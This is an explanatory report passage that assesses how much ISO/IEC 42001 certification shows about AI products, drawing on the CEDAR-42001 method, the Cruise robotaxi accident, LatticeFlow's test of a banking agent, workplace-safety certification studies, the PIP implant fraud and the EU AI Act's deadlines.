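The certificate that TÜV SÜD (2025) issued to the software company Unique ends with a restriction: "This certificate does not authorize the labelling of products or services." Unique can tell customers that its AI management system is certified, but it cannot put a certification label on its AI products.

Defenders of certification can reply that auditors see evidence about products. At the bank with the branch chatbot, an auditor would look at the test questions about fees, the results and the 2 per cent limit, but would not repeat the test. If the bank had written easy questions, the chatbot could pass and still mislead customers. An auditor with experience of language models might notice, but the standard does not specify how hard the questions must be.

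*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives an example of what testing can add. The researchers rebuilt a model that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film, and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the catalogue is for examining a single AI system. The original data contained too little information about people's age and race to assess fairness, so the researchers replaced it. Technical tests then exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance, and the researchers fixed those too.

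The study covered one system, and the researchers assessed their own work on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. It therefore cannot show how often a document review misses a fault.

### CEDAR-42001 and the Cruise robotaxi

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, examine how much an ISO/IEC 42001 audit reveals about machines such as robots and self-driving cars. In their view, conformity with the standard does not validate the safety or security of the machine. They propose a method for learning more from the audit evidence.

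The method splits clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. An assessor records the evidence for each question, and fixed rules turn the assessor's judgments into a finding, such as conformity or a major nonconformity. The method then adds details to the finding: the part of the machine or organisation concerned, the maturity of the practice, the maturity the risk requires, and a recommended action.

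For maturity, the assessor gives each practice five scores from 0 to 4. Three of them determine how much assurance the practice provides:

assurance = (monitoring + improvement + integration across the system) / 3

An average of 2.5 or more counts as high, and anything below 1.5 as low. Suppose a robot company follows a procedure for updating its software. The procedure conforms to the standard, but the company rarely checks whether it works, so the assessor gives it 2 for monitoring, 2 for improvement and 1 for integration. The average is 1.67, which is only medium.

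Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company with a fleet of mobile robots. Meridian had reliable emergency stops, but it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service, and it excluded the network that carried stop commands from the management system's scope. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90 per cent. Only 49 of those 143 practices, or 34 per cent, provided high assurance. Under four other ways of defining high assurance, the share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent.

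The researchers invented both the company and the scoring rule, so these percentages do not describe real certified companies. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, which it would have had to correct before a certification body could certify it. The study does show that an organisation can meet a requirement with a practice it barely monitors.

The researchers then applied the same questions to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the American company Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators also criticised how Cruise communicated and reported the accident.

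The public record contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Those answers showed one conformity and 50 nonconformities, concentrated in governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision. Cruise's incomplete disclosure and the pull-over manoeuvre both counted as major nonconformities, but better disclosure requires clear responsibilities and reviews, whereas making the manoeuvre safer means testing the control software and having a way to keep the car still.

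The lopsided result is unsurprising, since accident reports focus on what went wrong. The researchers also used Cruise only as an example, not as a company with a conforming AI management system. The case therefore does not show that certification failed, or that it would have prevented the accident. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might have found weaknesses in how Cruise reported incidents. But discovering that the car would drive off with a person underneath would probably have required testing or simulating that situation, which the audit does not involve.

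### A technical assessment of one Unique product

Unique AI has had its management system certified and has also had one of its products tested. It tells customers, "You must prove how your system behaves in practice."

LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent* (2026) reports on a product from Unique that helps bank advisers search for stocks, explain recommendations and write follow-up emails. LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that tests AI systems, assessed the product against guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator.

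| | TÜV SÜD's certificate | LatticeFlow AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unique's AI management system | One agent, on one version of Unique's platform |
| Yardstick | ISO/IEC 42001 | FINMA Guidance 08/2024 |
| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Automated tests and checks of the agent's functions |
| Result | Certificate valid for three years | "Comply" for four risks |

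LatticeFlow AI's team had the same access to the product as a bank using it. The team's tests covered seven types of task, including finding a single fact in a document, combining information from several documents, reading tables, doing calculations and keeping to a particular period.

The testers checked each answer by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each claim with the correct answer or the source document. Suppose the agent has to compare the return on equity of Microsoft and ABB, and the correct figures are 38.8 per cent for Microsoft and 28.6 per cent for ABB. If the agent gives 38.6 per cent for ABB but correctly says that Microsoft's figure is higher, a quick reader might accept the answer, whereas checking each claim would catch the error.

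The four risks were inadequate testing, insufficient monitoring, lack of explainability and lack of reproducibility. "Comply" means that the agent enables a bank to follow FINMA's guidance on that point, though a bank using the agent may still fail to follow it. The report gives no error rates and leaves each bank to set its own thresholds. A bank that accepts at most 2 per cent wrong answers cannot tell from the report whether the agent meets that limit.

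The agent's performance also depends on the documents a bank gives it, so LatticeFlow AI expects each bank to test it with its own data. The results apply to version 2025.52 of the platform, and a later version could behave differently. In its press release, LatticeFlow AI (2026) calls the project a joint initiative with Unique. A bank should therefore ask who paid for the tests, who chose them, and what the scores were.

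Even with these gaps, the assessment is better evidence about the agent than the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is, because someone outside Unique asked the agent questions and checked its answers.

### TÜV SÜD's own assessments of AI systems

TÜV SÜD also sells system-level assessments. Its voluntary certificate for the EU AI Act may cover only some of the Act's general technical requirements. For example, a product could be certified for its documentation and record-keeping even if no one had tested its accuracy. A buyer should ask for the list of requirements covered, the version tested and the test report.

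The IEEE CertifAIEd assessment of the logistics start-up Digicust examined the company's product more directly than an audit of its management system would have. But an ethics assessment does not have to measure how often the software misreads a shipping document, so a customer who depends on its accuracy would still need test results.

It is unconfirmed whether TÜV SÜD has assessed any of Unique's products in either way.

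### Why certification might still make AI safer

The case for certification is that AI often causes harm through neglect, when nobody is responsible for a system, nobody has written down what could go wrong, and nobody from outside asks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities and record its risks, and the certification body returns every year to check.

Without the management system, a clerk at the bank who noticed a wrong fee might correct it and tell nobody. The system would give the clerk a way to report the error and require someone to deal with it, and the next auditor could ask what happened.

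Kate Field, BSI's head of health and safety, makes a similar argument about workplace safety in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022). She thinks the value comes less from the certificate than from continual improvement and the auditor's "fresh pair of eyes". BSI has an interest in the argument because it sells certification, but the argument is plausible.

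A management system works only if the organisation looks for the right problems. If a bank tested its chatbot for errors about fees but never considered that it might reveal one customer's details to another, good records of the fee tests would not help. Audits are yearly, and AI suppliers may replace a model several times between them. The paperwork could also take staff time better spent on testing.

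It is not yet clear whether certified organisations have fewer AI incidents. The standard is only three years old, and Unique, an early client, has not yet completed its first three-year cycle. A good study would compare certified organisations with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. It would also have to account for the many AI errors that go unrecorded, since a newly certified company might report more incidents only because it had started counting them.

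### What happened with workplace safety

Researchers have done this kind of study for OHSAS 18001, an older standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires processes rather than results, but workplace safety is easier to measure than AI safety because employers record injuries.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. The certified workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones to begin with. To separate this from the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. According to BSI, the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

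With invented figures, the comparison works like this. Injuries at certified workplaces fall from 10 a year to 7, while injuries at the matched workplaces fall from 10 to 8.75. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of certification is:

7 / 8.75 − 1 = −0.20, or a 20 per cent reduction

The researchers estimated a 20 per cent reduction in injuries and illnesses, and a 24 per cent reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. But matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A new manager who cared about safety might have sought the certificate and also bought better equipment, and the equipment might have prevented the injuries.

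A Danish study found no such effect. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that did not, using data from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower than that of the other workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. The total number of reportable accidents did not fall either.

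The Danish result could mean that preparing for the audit made workplaces safer before they were certified, or that safer workplaces are more likely to seek a certificate. The two studies had different results for the period after certification, but in both, certified workplaces were safer on average than others.

If the same holds for AI, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a modest sign that a company is more careful than its competitors. That sign would weaken if large customers demanded the certificate from every supplier, because careless companies would then get it too. The 20 per cent figure should not be applied to AI, because the harms, technology and records are different.

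### The PIP breast implants

Good average results among certified companies don't rule out cheating by one of them. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, which is not part of the TÜV SÜD group, had audited PIP's quality system for years without discovering this. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later convicted the company's founder.

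Patients sued TÜV Rheinland in several countries, with differing results. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an auditor in its position had no general duty to test the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act if there were signs that the implants might not meet the requirements.

The PIP case shows how a company can satisfy auditors with its records while selling a different product from the one they describe. An AI company could do the same by showing auditors the test results for one model and giving customers a cheaper one. A laboratory test of the gel would have exposed PIP, and a test of the model that customers use could expose the AI company. PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it does not show how often quality audits fail.

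### The certificate and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan or a job. According to the European Commission's request for standards under the Act, a high-risk system has a "presumption of conformity" under Article 40 if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The system is then presumed to meet only the requirements that the standard covers.

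ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these standards. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post on the European alternative, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat the voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance, and warns that the mistake could create liability.

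For example, the Act has requirements for the data behind the bank's loan model. A company-wide policy on data quality could satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor even if the model's data didn't meet those requirements.

The European alternative, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, links it especially to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

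EN 18286 is now a harmonised standard for quality management under the EU AI Act, but TÜV SÜD's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company that needs to comply with Article 17 of the Act should compare its system with EN 18286 and fill the gaps. Even full conformity with EN 18286 would not show that a particular model is accurate or secure, because those requirements are in a different part of the Act.

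The EU has also postponed the main deadlines through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates that matter most to a certificate holder are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

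The postponement did not affect the AI Act's transparency rules (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The EU has already begun enforcing them (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in December 2026 would expire after both of the later deadlines. The bank could therefore have a valid certificate in January 2028 and still be breaking the law with its loan model.

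Work done for the certificate can still make it easier to comply with the Act. Dhiman recommends keeping one set of records, so that the auditor and the regulator can use the same performance tests, decision logs and bias evaluations. For the loan model, the bank would have to add whatever else the Act requires of that system. It would also have to check whether the bank counts as the model's provider or only its user, because the two have different duties.
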